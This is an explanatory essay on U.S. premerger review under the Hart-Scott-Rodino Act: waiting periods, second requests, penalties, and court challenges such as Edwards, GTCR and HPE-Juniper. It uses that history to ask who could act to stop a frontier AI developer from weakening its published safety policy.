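# Premerger waiting periods, the power to block, and who could stop an AI safety policy from being weakened

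## Why companies must wait before merging, and the question this raises for AI safety policies

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (HSR Act) requires companies that plan a large merger to notify the federal government and wait before completing it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) share the job of reviewing mergers. During the waiting period, their staff decide whether the merger looks likely to harm competition. If it does, the agencies can go to court to stop it before it closes and ownership changes hands.

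A similar delay could apply to changes in AI safety policies. Companies that train the most capable AI models publish these policies, which say how they will test their models for severe dangers and what they will do if they find any. The companies write the policies themselves and can loosen them. A waiting period would require time between the announcement of a looser policy and the day it takes effect. It is unclear whether this delay would help. During a merger's waiting period, two agencies with lawyers and statutory authority review the deal, but it is an open question who would review a change to a safety policy.

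### Merger law before 1976

Congress banned anticompetitive mergers long before it required companies to wait before merging. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, passed in 1914 and strengthened in 1950, forbids a merger that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The word "may" lets the government act on a prediction of harm. But the 1914 law did not require companies to tell the government about a merger in advance. According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, companies often closed troubling deals before the antitrust agencies had a proper chance to review them. Antitrust lawyers called the deals that companies rushed through to avoid the government "midnight deals".

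In the most notorious case, the El Paso Natural Gas Company, the only out-of-state supplier of gas to California, bought Pacific Northwest Pipeline in 1957. Pacific Northwest had been trying to enter the California market. The DOJ sued that year, and in 1964 the Supreme Court held that the merger violated Section 7 and called for divestiture without delay. Divestiture means selling or splitting off what the buyer had acquired. It took another ten years, and the FTC counts 17 years of litigation and eight trips to the Supreme Court in total.

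El Paso's conduct made commercial sense. By the FTC's account, Congress concluded from this case and others like it that companies had strong incentives to close a suspect merger quickly and quietly and then drag out the lawsuit. The buyer collected the profits while the case went on, and the government would probably win only a partial or "token" divestiture at the end. So the ban did little to deter a company that knew how earlier cases had ended.

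A court may be unable to undo a merger after it closes, for both practical and legal reasons. Dale Collins (2026) explains in *Merger Antitrust Law*, his notes for a course at Georgetown, that the buyer may by then have fired key employees, shut or sold plants, ended research programs and merged the two companies' operations. A judge can order the buyer to sell the buildings and the brand, but the team that made the smaller company a serious competitor may be gone. Representative Peter Rodino, the HSR Act's main sponsor in the House, compared the job to trying to "unscramble an omelet". The FTC also notes that even when an agency proved a merger unlawful, the traditional principles judges use to choose a remedy often ruled out unwinding it. In those cases, the merger went on harming consumers indefinitely.

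The economist Kenneth Elzinga measured how often this happened in his doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Relief Decrees in Antimerger Cases* (Elzinga 1967), and in an article that grew out of it, *The Antimerger Law: Pyrrhic Victories?* (Elzinga 1969). He used the agencies' own files to trace what had become of the companies in 39 cases that the government had won or settled. He judged the relief by whether the divested business ended up independent of the buyer and whether it could survive on its own. He rated it successful in 6 cases, sufficient in 4, deficient in 8 and unsuccessful in 21, so it failed or nearly failed in 29 of the 39, about three in four. When he also counted how long the relief had taken, he rated more than three-quarters of the cases unsuccessful.

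Elzinga assigned the grades himself, and another economist might have graded some cases more generously. The sample also lacks a comparison group of mergers that the government stopped before closing. Still, many cases would have to be regraded to make 10 out of 39 a good record, and the obstacles he found in the files match the ones Collins describes. Someone had to rebuild a company that no longer existed separately, decide which pieces belonged to it, and find a suitable buyer. Officials often gave up on breaking the merged company apart and instead accepted orders about how it marketed its products, which Elzinga thought were ineffective and hard to enforce.

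He wanted courts to halt more mergers before they closed, and he wanted companies to give notice of their plans. In the thesis, he values notice only because it makes early court action easier.

The FTC had tried requiring companies to give notice of mergers without requiring them to wait. Starting in 1967, it required 60 days' notice of certain mergers, at first in cement and food distribution, under its power to demand reports from companies. In 1969 it extended the program to large mergers generally, covering companies with at least $250 million in assets or sales that bought a company with at least $10 million. Critics disputed the FTC's authority to do this, and in 1974 it dropped the 60-day requirement and asked only for a report within days of an agreement in principle. The FTC says that none of these programs obliged companies to delay their plans, so a merger could close even if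 officials had learned of it in time.

### What the HSR Act changed

President Ford signed the HSR Act on September 30, 1976, and FTC regulations put it into operation in 1978. The Act required companies to report large mergers to both agencies and barred them from closing until a set time had passed, usually 30 days at first and longer if an agency asks for more information. In Ford's words, the agencies could now bring suit "before often irreversible steps have been taken". Collins stresses that the Act is procedural. It did not change Section 7's test of which mergers are lawful, and a company that files and waits can still be challenged later. Before 1976, the government usually challenged a merger after one company had already absorbed its rival. Afterward, it could sue while the two companies were still separate, and a judge who agreed could block the merger without having to break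 up a combined company.

According to the Cato Institute's *premerger notification*, a bill that two of the sponsors, Senators Hart and Scott, introduced in 1975 would have gone further. It would have let the agencies freeze a merger until a federal court decided whether it was legal, merely by certifying to the court that the public interest required the freeze. The Antitrust Division called this provision "crucial", but Congress left it out. The Act therefore guarantees the agencies some time, but what they can achieve in that time depends on powers found elsewhere in the law.

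The FTC reports that the agencies' ability to get timely and effective relief has improved significantly since 1978, and Rodino said 25 years later that the Act had "transformed merger enforcement". Both had a stake in the Act's success. But Collins, who writes for future lawyers on both sides, observes that almost every significant merger case now starts from an HSR filing. Cases like El Paso have become the exception.

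### Safety policies and what it means to weaken one

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety policy is its published rules for testing those models for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and for responding to the risks it finds. Laws often call this document a "frontier AI framework". California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

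The first of these policies appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In most of these policies, the developer names a dangerous ability as a threshold, tests whether a model has reached it, and promises stronger safeguards if it has. Nine of the twelve companies also stated conditions for holding back a model's release, and eight stated conditions for stopping its development.

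All twelve allowed for later changes to the policy, and for good reason. Developers learn more about the risks over time, and a rule from 2023 may turn out to be useless or aimed at the wrong danger. A change counts as a weakening only if it removes or loosens a commitment the developer had made.

METR quotes OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, as saying that the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. In biology and chemistry, a model counts as High if it gives real help to a novice, someone with only basic technical training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. If OpenAI changed this definition to count only help to trained experts, the commitment to minimize risks could stay unchanged. But OpenAI could then start selling, the next day, a model it would have had to hold back for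 more safeguards under the old policy.

The comparison with mergers is imperfect because a company can restore a policy's old wording in an afternoon, while nobody could restore Pacific Northwest Pipeline that quickly. What the company does under the new wording may be harder to undo. If a novice gets working instructions from a model released under the looser rule, restoring the old wording will not take those instructions back.

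### The claim about waiting periods

The history of the HSR Act suggests that a waiting period works mainly when some party can act during it, so asking AI developers to wait may not be enough. The claim about waiting periods rests on three premises.

1. Delay alone changes nothing unless someone acts.
2. The act must be able to stop or alter the outcome.
3. The actor must be able to act before the period ends.

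If every merger lawyer at the FTC and the DOJ stopped working for a year, companies would still file their forms and wait 30 days, but then they would close the same deals. Something close to this already happens with most mergers, because the agencies find nothing wrong with them. In fiscal 2025 companies reported 2,006 transactions, and the agencies took enforcement action against 18, two of which were not reported under the HSR Act. For nearly all the others, as far as anyone can observe, the waiting period changed only the closing date. The agencies cannot count the mergers that companies never proposed because they expected trouble. Collins tells his students that antitrust questions "do not materialize out of thin air". Someone needs both a reason and the institutional means to raise them.

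The premise about stopping or altering the outcome is deliberately broad. Only five of those 18 actions were contested lawsuits. In the other thirteen, the companies settled, restructured the deal or abandoned it. An agency can therefore change a merger without a judge ruling on it. But companies would be unlikely to give up so much to an official who could only complain.

El Paso illustrates the premise about timing. The DOJ had the right to sue, had the law on its side and eventually won in the Supreme Court, but it had no way to get a remedy before the merger closed. A waiting period too short for anyone to use would leave an objector in much the same position.

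A party has a *usable power to block* if it gets notice in time, has a right to act, has a legal standard to apply, can get a remedy before the challenged act takes place, and has enough staff and the will to act. A body can have strong formal powers and still lack one of these. Before 1976, the agencies had the right and the standard but achieved little with them, as Elzinga's 39 cases show.

The claim is that waiting periods work mainly, but not only, through someone's power to block. Delay can also help when nobody has that power. Executives might reconsider a change once they had to explain it in public. Employees or customers might object, and a company might listen even though it did not have to. Even a bare postponement keeps the old rule in force for a few more weeks, which helps if a dangerous model is due for release in those weeks. A single such case would refute "only", but "mainly"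 would still hold as long as these cases are rarer or weaker than the ones in which someone had the power to act. If waiting periods worked only through a power to block, a waiting period for safety policies would be pointless until someone had that power. If they work mainly that way, one could be worth having sooner, though nobody should expect it to achieve what the HSR Act does.

The history before 1976 supports only half of this. It shows that a power to sue is of little use when companies can close a merger first. But it includes no period when companies had to wait and nobody could do anything about their plans, so it can't show how useful a delay is by itself.

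## How the waiting period and the second request work

For most large mergers, the HSR process consists of filing a form, paying a fee and waiting a month. If neither agency has acted by then, the companies may close the deal without anyone's approval. According to the FTC's guide to HSR timing, the agencies do not send a letter to tell them so. The Act automatically delays the deal only for this first waiting period, and any further delay depends on an agency's action.

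### Who must file and what they send

The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, forbids a company to acquire another's voting shares or assets above a certain value until both companies have notified the agencies and the waiting period has ended. The FTC adjusts the dollar thresholds each year in line with the gross national product. Steptoe & Johnson's *FTC’s 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds* lists the figures in force since February 17, 2026. A buyer that would hold more than $535.5 million of the target's shares and assets after the deal must file regardless of the companies' size. For holdings between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, the companies generally have to file only if one has at least $267.8 million in annual sales or assets and the other has at least $26.8 million.

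The thresholds apply to everything the buyer would hold after the deal, so a small purchase can trigger a filing if the buyer already owns a large stake. Even so, most deals fall below the thresholds. FTC analysis cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) suggests that reportable deals make up around 15 to 20 percent of U.S. deal activity.

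The Act also exempts some large purchases, such as ordinary purchases of goods, most bonds, and stakes of up to 10 percent bought solely as an investment. The investment exemption depends on the buyer's intent. Ryan Cohen, the chief executive of GameStop, agreed to pay $985,320 after the government alleged that he intended to influence Wells Fargo's business decisions when he bought its shares without filing.

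On the form, the companies give data about the deal, their industry and their own businesses. They also attach what lawyers call "Item 4" documents, which the law firm Wachtell Lipton describes as papers about the deal that discuss subjects such as markets, market shares, competition and synergies (the expected gains from combining). These papers are useful because they were usually written to help decide whether to do the deal, before anyone was arguing with the government. If a board presentation describes the target as the buyer's closest rival, agency staff have a good reason to look further. The FTC has estimated that a filing on the current form takes an average of 37 hours to prepare.

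The agencies must keep all this confidential unless it becomes relevant in a legal proceeding, though Congress can see it. A filing therefore notifies only the two agencies. Customers and competitors find out about a deal if the companies announce it or the news leaks.

### The first 30 days

The waiting period starts when both agencies have complete filings from both companies. If the companies have not paid the fee or have left something out, the filing can "bounce", and the period does not start until they fix it. The period lasts 30 days for most deals, but 15 days for certain sales out of bankruptcy and for cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash directly for their stock. In a tender offer, the period starts with the buyer's filing alone.

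Both agencies read every filing, but only one investigates a given deal. They decide between themselves which one, in a step they call clearance. At this stage the staff have the form, the attached documents and anything else the companies agree to hand over.

If the staff see no problem, the companies may not have to wait the full 30 days. Either company can ask for early termination, and if both agencies agree, the deal can close at once. According to the FTC, companies requested early termination for 911 deals in fiscal 2025 and received it for 265. That share is low by past standards (in fiscal 2019 it was 1,107 of 1,507), but the agencies had suspended early termination until February 2025, so the share is a poor measure of how troubling the deals were.

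Staff may also reach the end of the month with doubts that a few more weeks could settle. The buyer can then withdraw its filing and refile within two business days, without a new fee, to start another 30-day period. It can do this only once, before the first period ends, and only if the deal has not materially changed. The buyer gives up a month but may avoid a much longer investigation. An agency that wants more time cannot make the buyer refile.

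When the period ends, the companies have a year to close the merger before they must file again. The government can still sue even if it took no action during the 30 days, but if the companies have already merged, it has to try to break them up, as it did with El Paso. The Congressional Research Service describes challenges to completed mergers as rare.

### The second request

To keep the deal on hold, an agency must issue a second request before the first waiting period ends. The Act lets it demand any further information or documents "relevant to the proposed acquisition" from the companies and their directors, officers, employees and agents. In practice, this can include years of internal emails, business plans, and detailed sales and price data.

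The second request pauses the waiting period until both companies reach substantial compliance, meaning they have answered fully enough to start a final period of another 30 days, or 10 days for cash tender offers and bankruptcy sales. The companies themselves certify that they have complied. The Act allows an incomplete response with a statement of reasons, but if the response falls substantially short, the agency can go to a federal district court, which can order the company to comply and must extend the waiting period until it does.

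Each agency must name a senior official, with no direct responsibility for the case, to hear companies that argue a request is unduly burdensome or that they have already complied with it. Congress also barred courts from extending the waiting period for a tender offer on the ground that the target has failed to respond, since a company that did not want to be bought could otherwise stall the bid by ignoring the agency's questions.

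A company also risks a penalty if it falsely certifies its response. When the health insurer UnitedHealth tried to buy Amedisys, a home health company, the DOJ accused Amedisys of falsely certifying that it had answered the DOJ's requests truthfully and completely. Amedisys paid a $1.1 million penalty as part of a settlement that a court approved in December 2025.

An imaginary deal shows how the periods fit together.

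| Day | Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday, March 2 | Both agencies receive complete filings |
| 30 | Wednesday, April 1 | One agency issues a second request, and the clock stops |
| 150 | Thursday, July 30 | Both companies certify substantial compliance, and the final 30 days begin |
| 180 | Saturday, August 29 | The final period would end, but a period that ends on a weekend runs through the next business day |
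| 183 | Tuesday, September 1 | The companies may close unless a court has stopped them or they have promised to wait longer |

If the agency had done nothing by April 1, the companies could have closed on April 2. If the buyer had withdrawn its filing on March 31 and refiled on April 2, the agencies would have had until May 4 to decide whether to issue a second request.

The companies spent 120 of the 180 days gathering their answers. If they had done it in 60, they could have closed about two months sooner, and the staff would still have had only 30 days to study the complete response. The companies therefore control how fast they answer, although the agency decides how much to ask for. Companies that can afford enough lawyers can answer quickly, leaving the staff a month to review a huge amount of material. Slow companies give the staff more time but delay their own deal, and their filing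 expires if they have not complied within 18 months.

The agency cannot extend the final waiting period itself. Only a district court can, and the Act allows this only when the companies have not substantially complied. An agency that needs more time has to persuade the companies to sign a timing agreement, in which they promise to delay closing but the statutory waiting period stays the same.

### How many deals get a second request, and how long the investigations last

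Companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal 2025. The FTC excluded incomplete filings and others that could not lawfully receive a second request, which left 1,944. The FTC or the DOJ got clearance to investigate 189 of these (9.7 percent). The agencies issued second requests in 41 investigations, 20 from the FTC and 21 from the DOJ, or 2.1 percent of the 1,944 transactions.

The agencies focus mainly on the biggest deals. They got clearance to investigate 10 of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion and issued second requests in 4. Among the 195 deals worth between $200 million and $300 million, they got clearance to investigate 7 and issued no second requests.

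Over the past decade, between 1.6 and 3.0 percent of deals each year received a second request. The share was lowest in fiscal 2022. In fiscal 2020, companies reported 1,637 transactions and the agencies issued 48 second requests. Two years later, companies reported 3,152 transactions and the agencies issued 47. The extra deals may have been mostly harmless, or the agencies may have had only enough staff for about 50 deep investigations a year. The totals don't show which explanation is right, but if staffing was the limit, some deals that closed in 2022 would have received a second request in a quieter year.

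The best current figures on how long these investigations last come from *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), the law firm Akin's study of public announcements and company disclosures. Investigations that ended in the first half of 2026 took 9.1 months on average, with 8.0 at the DOJ and 10.4 at the FTC. The average was regularly under eight months before 2015 and peaked at 13.1 in the third quarter of 2025.

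Akin's breakdown of outcomes for the first half of 2026 covers only 16 investigations, and the study misses any that neither side disclosed. It also appears to measure from when the companies sign or announce the deal, so its nine-month average includes time before they filed anything. That explains some of the gap between the average and the six months in the example, and timing agreements probably explain much of the rest.

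Akin attributes the recent drop to the Trump administration's efforts to speed up reviews. The DOJ has announced a return to "targeted" second requests, in which its staff say which items they want first and may excuse the companies from providing the rest. Akin, which advises merging companies, welcomes the change. The lower average could mean that staff are reaching the same decisions sooner or that they are looking less closely.

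### Penalties for closing early or filing badly

A company that breaks the Act's filing or waiting rules owes a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each day of the violation. The maximum would normally have risen with inflation in 2026. But the White House budget director, Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the price data needed for the adjustment.

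The daily penalties are small compared with the price of a very large deal. A company that closed a $1 billion merger 30 days early would risk about $1.6 million, less than 0.2 percent of the price. If these penalties were the only sanction, some buyers might treat them as a fee for skipping the wait. But the agencies can still sue over the merger itself, and if a company has not properly filed or answered a second request, a court can issue any other order it thinks necessary.

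The agencies find violations by reading the business press and listening to competitors, customers and suppliers. Sometimes the companies report themselves, and in fiscal 2025 the agencies received 31 late "corrective" filings for deals that had already closed. The agencies generally seek no penalty for a first failure to file if it was an honest mistake and the company corrects it promptly.

A buyer can also break the rules by starting to run the other company before the deal officially closes, which antitrust lawyers call gun jumping. Verdun Oil agreed to buy another oil producer, EP Energy, for $1.4 billion. According to the government's complaint, EP let Verdun and XCL Resources, a company under the same management as Verdun, take control of significant parts of its daily operations before closing. The three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, about 0.4 percent of the purchase price,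 and the court entered final judgment in February 2026. The principle matters more than the small penalty, because the Act would do little if a buyer could take control in practice during the waiting period.

The largest HSR penalty concerned the documents companies send with the form. In January 2025 the DOJ sued KKR, a private equity firm, over at least 16 deals from 2021 and 2022. According to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026), the DOJ alleged that KKR had altered documents in its filings for eight deals, omitted required documents for ten, and made no filing for two, with some deals involving more than one violation. The DOJ's complaint (2025) describes a KKR partner telling a subordinate to "revise" a chart "for HSR purposes", after which the subordinate deleted material on "Competitive Behavior" from a presentation about the company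 KKR wanted to buy.

The DOJ sought more than $650 million. At the current daily maximum, that equals roughly 12,000 days of violation, or about two years for each deal, so a modest daily rate can add up when nobody corrects a bad filing. On August 26, 2026, the two sides announced a $250 million settlement, more than 20 times any earlier HSR penalty. A federal court in New York approved it two days later, according to Medina, Whittaker and Lang (2026), in *Private equity firm KKR to pay $250M for alleged HSR Act violations*. KKR had denied the claims, and because it settled, they never went to trial. In April, Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Won Access to KKR’s Emails With Lawyers* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that prosecutors were also running a criminal investigation.

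For most of the 16 deals, the agencies had their 30 days, but the DOJ alleged that KKR had not given them documents that might have led them to investigate. A company that hides such documents can defeat the purpose of a waiting period without shortening it.

### How much the agencies must know for 30 days to be enough

Even an honest filing may leave out information the staff need. In 2024 the FTC, with the DOJ's agreement, rewrote the form in what it described as the first top-to-bottom review since the Act passed. The new form, which took effect on February 10, 2025, required companies to describe their supply relationships, products they were still developing, their acquisitions over the previous five years, and the people and investors who could influence the combined company. The FTC estimated that it would take an average of about 105 hours to complete, compared with 37 for the old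 form and 144 for the first draft of the new one. All five commissioners voted for the final version.

The agencies review about 2,000 deals a year and have only a month to decide whether each is one of the few that need a second request. They argue that, with the old form, their staff spend part of that month finding basic facts that the companies could have supplied on the first day. If the staff don't notice a problem by day 30, it will probably go unchallenged.

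The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and on February 12, 2026 a federal district court in Texas vacated, or canceled, the rule that created the new form. The Act lets the FTC demand what is "necessary and appropriate" for judging a merger. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court read this to mean that the benefits of a new demand must reasonably outweigh its costs. The court put the costs at about $139.3 million a year in executives' and lawyers' time. As for benefits, the FTC had not named any illegal merger in the old form's 46 years that the new one would have prevented.

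The FTC had also argued that better information would save its staff time and lead to narrower second requests. The court answered that 92 percent of reported deals prompt no investigation, so every filer would pay for a benefit in at most 8 percent of cases. It thought the FTC should have considered cheaper options, such as asking filers to provide more information voluntarily or requesting it through more targeted second requests.

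The 92 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because any screening form, including the old one, takes everyone's time to find a few problems. The missing example is harder for the FTC to explain. The agencies could not be expected to list every merger that slipped through screening, since some may go unnoticed. But they do sometimes challenge mergers after closing, and if the old form had often let bad deals through, one of those cases should have supplied an example.

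The FTC appealed and asked to keep the new form in force while the case continued. Its lawyers warned in *Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026) that without the form, the agencies would "lack critical information during their initial premerger review". The appeals court refused on March 19, 2026, and the old form came back into use, though companies may still choose the new one. Baker Botts' *FTC Delays Ongoing HSR Litigation Leaving Current Form In Place* (2026) reports that on May 26 the court put the appeal on hold through December 31, 2026. The agencies had asked for the pause because they were considering a revised form, which they hoped to propose by the end of the year. A&O Shearman's *The HSR rollercoaster* forecasts a final version in early to mid-2028.

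Until then, the law firm Katten points out, the staff can still get the same information by asking the companies to provide it voluntarily during the first 30 days or by demanding it in a second request. This helps much more with deals that already look suspicious than with deals that look harmless on the old form, because the staff have to suspect something before they know to ask.

Congress could give the agencies more time instead of more information. A 2022 bill would have lengthened the first waiting period from 30 days to 120 for deals other than tender offers. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it adopted the new form, also called for a longer wait, arguing that Congress chose 30 days when the agencies received far fewer and much simpler filings. A longer first period would let the staff find out more for themselves, but it would also delay the harmless deals, which are most of them,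 unless the agencies released them early.

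## The power to block a merger, and the timing agreements it produces

Neither the FTC nor the DOJ can block a merger on its own before the deal closes. An agency that objects has to ask a federal court for an injunction, an order that stops the companies from closing. If the waiting period ends without an injunction, and the companies have not promised to wait longer, they may close.

The DOJ sues under Section 15 of the Clayton Act, which lets it ask a federal district court to "prevent and restrain" unlawful mergers. The FTC relies on Section 13(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it seek a preliminary injunction when it has reason to believe that a company is about to break a law the FTC enforces and that stopping the company would serve the public interest. The HSR Act requires courts to hear either agency's request for a preliminary injunction as early as practicable.

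The DOJ has no tribunal of its own, so a district judge hears its whole case and decides whether the merger is lawful. At the FTC, an administrative judge holds a full trial inside the agency. The commissioners can review the result and order the companies to abandon or undo the merger, and the companies can then appeal to a federal appeals court. The FTC also goes to a district court because its internal case doesn't stop the companies from completing the merger in the meantime.

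The European Commission, which reviews large mergers that affect the European Union, can prohibit a merger by its own decision, without going to a judge, as it did with the rail businesses of Siemens and Alstom in 2019. Companies may not close a merger they have notified until the Commission clears it. They can challenge a prohibition in the EU's courts, but few deals last that long. In 2016 the Commission prohibited the mobile operator Three from buying its British rival O2. Three won its first appeal in 2020, long after the deal had been abandoned, and a higher court later set that judgment aside.

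An American agency therefore has to persuade a court before it can block a merger, while in Europe the companies have to go to court to overturn a block. The American system gives companies more protection from a mistaken or hostile regulator, but it requires an agency to have enough lawyers, economists and evidence to go to court, usually within weeks of deciding that a merger is unlawful.

### What the judge decides

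The FTC's test came up in a ruling on a dispute over medical coatings. Judge Jeffrey Cummings read the ruling out by telephone on November 10, 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Transcript of Telephonic Proceedings* (2025). The private equity firm GTCR, which owned Biocoat, wanted to buy Surmodics. Biocoat and Surmodics both make slippery coatings that help doctors move catheters and similar devices through the body.

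Someone who wants a preliminary injunction normally has to show that they are likely to win the case, that they will suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the order is in the public interest. The companies argued that a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Starbucks v. McKinney*, held the FTC to all four requirements. Cummings disagreed, because the Supreme Court had made an exception for cases in which Congress clearly chose a different test, and the appeals court above him had decided in 1988 that Congress did so in Section 13(b).

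Under that section, the judge estimates how likely the FTC is to win in the end and then weighs the public and private interests for and against an injunction. The FTC has to raise questions "so serious, substantial, difficult and doubtful" that they deserve a full investigation and trial. It does not have to show irreparable harm or prove that the merger is illegal. Cummings added that judges may not rubber-stamp the FTC's requests, and that a "fair or tenable" chance of winning is not enough.

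Judges estimate the FTC's chances by shifting the burden of producing evidence between the agency and the companies. The agency first defines the market and shows that the merger would leave it too concentrated, which creates a presumption of harm. The companies then offer evidence against the presumption. If their evidence is good enough, the agency has to produce more of its own. The final burden of persuading the judge always stays with the agency.

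Section 13(b) does not cover the DOJ, so in principle the DOJ must meet the ordinary test to get a preliminary injunction. This matters less in practice because companies often agree not to merge until after a full trial of the DOJ's case.

A preliminary injunction blocks a merger only until the full case ends, and the companies might still win that case, but they seldom wait to find out. Merger contracts usually have an "outside date", after which either side can walk away, and GTCR's was November 25, fifteen days after the ruling. Loan commitments can also expire, and employees who don't know who will own their company next year start looking for other jobs. Cummings expected GTCR and Surmodics to abandon their deal if he ruled against them, and he counted that among the harms an injunction would do. The judge's ruling on a preliminary injunction therefore often decides whether the merger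 will happen at all, even though the agency has to prove less than it would at a full trial.

### Three cases and the six parts of a usable power to block

When the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences, it had all six parts of a usable power to block: timely notice, a right to act, a legal standard, a remedy available before the merger closed, enough staff, and the will to act.

Over two days in July 2024, Edwards, a large maker of heart valves, agreed to buy two small companies, JC Medical and JenaValve. They were the only companies running U.S. clinical trials of a valve that doctors could insert through a catheter to treat aortic regurgitation (AR), in which blood leaks back into the heart. The only federally approved treatment was open-heart surgery. The JC Medical purchase left JenaValve's chief executive "totally blindsided", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's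 *Memorandum Opinion Granting Plaintiff's Petition for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Another employee said Edwards had "just bought the AR market".

Edwards closed the JC Medical deal immediately, but the $945 million JenaValve deal had to wait for review, so the FTC had notice of it before it closed. On August 6, 2025, the commissioners voted 3–0 to challenge the deal, and the FTC sued the same day. In about two months, the two sides deposed dozens of witnesses and went through thousands of documents, which an understaffed agency could not have done. After a six-day hearing, the judge granted the injunction on January 9, 2026. The FTC reported that Edwards then dropped the deal, so the administrative trial the agency had set for April was no longer needed.

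The legal standard mattered here because neither valve was on sale in the United States, so there were no market shares to measure. A law that required proof of harm to existing customers would have been much harder to use. According to A&O Shearman's *Federal District Court Grants Preliminary Injunction Blocking Pre-Commercial Heart Valve Acquisition* (2026), the judge declined to presume harm from concentration and relied instead on direct evidence that the two developers were racing each other and that a single owner would have less reason to hurry. Edwards argued that its money and expertise would get JenaValve's valve to patients sooner, but the judge found this speculative.

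The FTC also had all six parts against GTCR, but it lost. GTCR had agreed in May 2024 to buy Surmodics for about $627 million. The FTC sued on March 6, 2025, and Illinois and Minnesota later joined it. Seven weeks after the FTC sued, GTCR offered for the first time to sell part of Biocoat. In July it signed a contract to sell some of Biocoat's coatings, its brand names and a factory to Integer, a large medical device manufacturer, if the merger went ahead. Eleven employees would move to Integer.

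The FTC rejected this offer as a settlement, so Cummings had to judge the merger with the sale included. The FTC's economist had calculated that, without competition from Surmodics, Biocoat would have an incentive to raise its prices by 28 percent or more. But the calculation left out Integer, which Cummings was persuaded would compete vigorously. He also noted that no customer had testified to fearing such price increases, and he refused the injunction.

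A temporary restraining order was due to expire the next night, on a federal holiday, and the FTC's lawyer asked for another week to consider an appeal. GTCR's lawyer accused the agency of trying to "run out the clock" until the outside date. Cummings gave the FTC until November 17. That day, the FTC and the two states said they would not appeal, and the merger was free to close, according to JD Supra's *Trump Administration FTC's First Merger Challenge Fails as Court Accepts Parties' "Fix"*.

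Although the FTC did not win the case, it argues in its annual report that the lawsuit still left consumers better off because it prompted the sale to Integer. The timing supports this, since GTCR offered the sale only after the FTC sued. But the FTC had told the court that the same sale was inadequate, and the coatings that GTCR sold brought in only about 10 percent of Biocoat's revenue. Whether the sale replaced the lost competition depends on how hard Integer competes over the next few years.

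The DOJ's challenge to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) shows how a power to block a merger can fail because the agency lacks the will to use it. The DOJ sued in January 2025 to stop HPE from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion, alleging that the companies were the second and third largest providers of wireless networks for businesses. In June, shortly before the trial, the DOJ settled. HPE agreed to sell its Instant On business, which serves smaller customers, and to license some of Juniper's software to competitors. The companies closed the merger within days.

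Roger Alford, the Antitrust Division's second-ranking official until the DOJ fired him, said that two DOJ officials had "perverted justice" to settle the case, according to the Daily Journal's *HPE's $14B Juniper acquisition wins federal court approval*. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Court to Reject Corrupted $14B Hewlett Packard Enterprises* alleges that Gail Slater, who led the division, and her top deputies faced threats, were sidelined from the decisive negotiations, and were eventually forced out by the DOJ. Slater left in February 2026.

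A coalition of states asked a court to reject the settlement under the Tunney Act, a 1974 law that requires a judge to decide whether a DOJ antitrust settlement is in the public interest. HPE already owned Juniper by then. Bloomberg Law's *HPE-Juniper Integration Allowed as Judge Reviews Settlement* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Judge Casey Pitts refused to stop HPE from combining the businesses while he considered the case, because the states had not shown that combining them would irreparably harm competition. He approved the settlement on August 12.

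The two sides describe this ruling differently. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended the settlement for HPE, stresses that the judge rejected each of the states' substantive challenges. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* stresses that the judge called the settlement "limited" and approved it after the administration threatened to dismiss the lawsuit, which would have left no remedy. Both accounts can be true. A judge can reject a settlement but can't force the DOJ to take the merger to trial, and this judge approved the settlement despite finding that the parties had violated the law's disclosure rules. The Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) quotes experts who doubt that the Act can still police such deals.

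The approval is therefore weak evidence that the settlement fixed the problem. The allegations of improper influence come from a fired official and from states that were fighting the settlement, and the DOJ's leaders may simply have thought the case was weak. But the agency had the same notice, legal rights and staff in June as in January, and the same president was in office. Its leaders no longer wanted to go as far. The states wanted to go further, but they had no way to get a remedy before the merger closed.

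### How the 18 enforcement actions of fiscal 2025 ended

Five of the 18 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025 were contested lawsuits, including the Edwards, GTCR and HPE cases. The FTC breaks down all 18 as follows.

| Outcome | FTC | DOJ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested lawsuit | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Consent settlement | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Companies abandoned the deal before a lawsuit | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Companies restructured the deal | 0 | 4 | 4 |
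| **Total** | **8** | **10** | **18** |

Judges decided whether to block the Edwards and GTCR deals, but the DOJ settled its contested lawsuits against HPE and UnitedHealth. The settlement with UnitedHealth let the company buy Amedisys if it sold at least 164 home health and hospice locations in 19 states.

In a consent settlement, the companies accept conditions and the agency lets the rest of the merger proceed. Alimentation Couche-Tard, which owns Circle K, sold 35 gas stations so that it could buy others from Giant Eagle. The conditions can also address an administration's other concerns. When the advertising group Omnicom bought its rival Interpublic, the FTC barred the combined company from coordinating to steer advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' political views. The FTC defends this condition as a way to protect competition between ad agencies.

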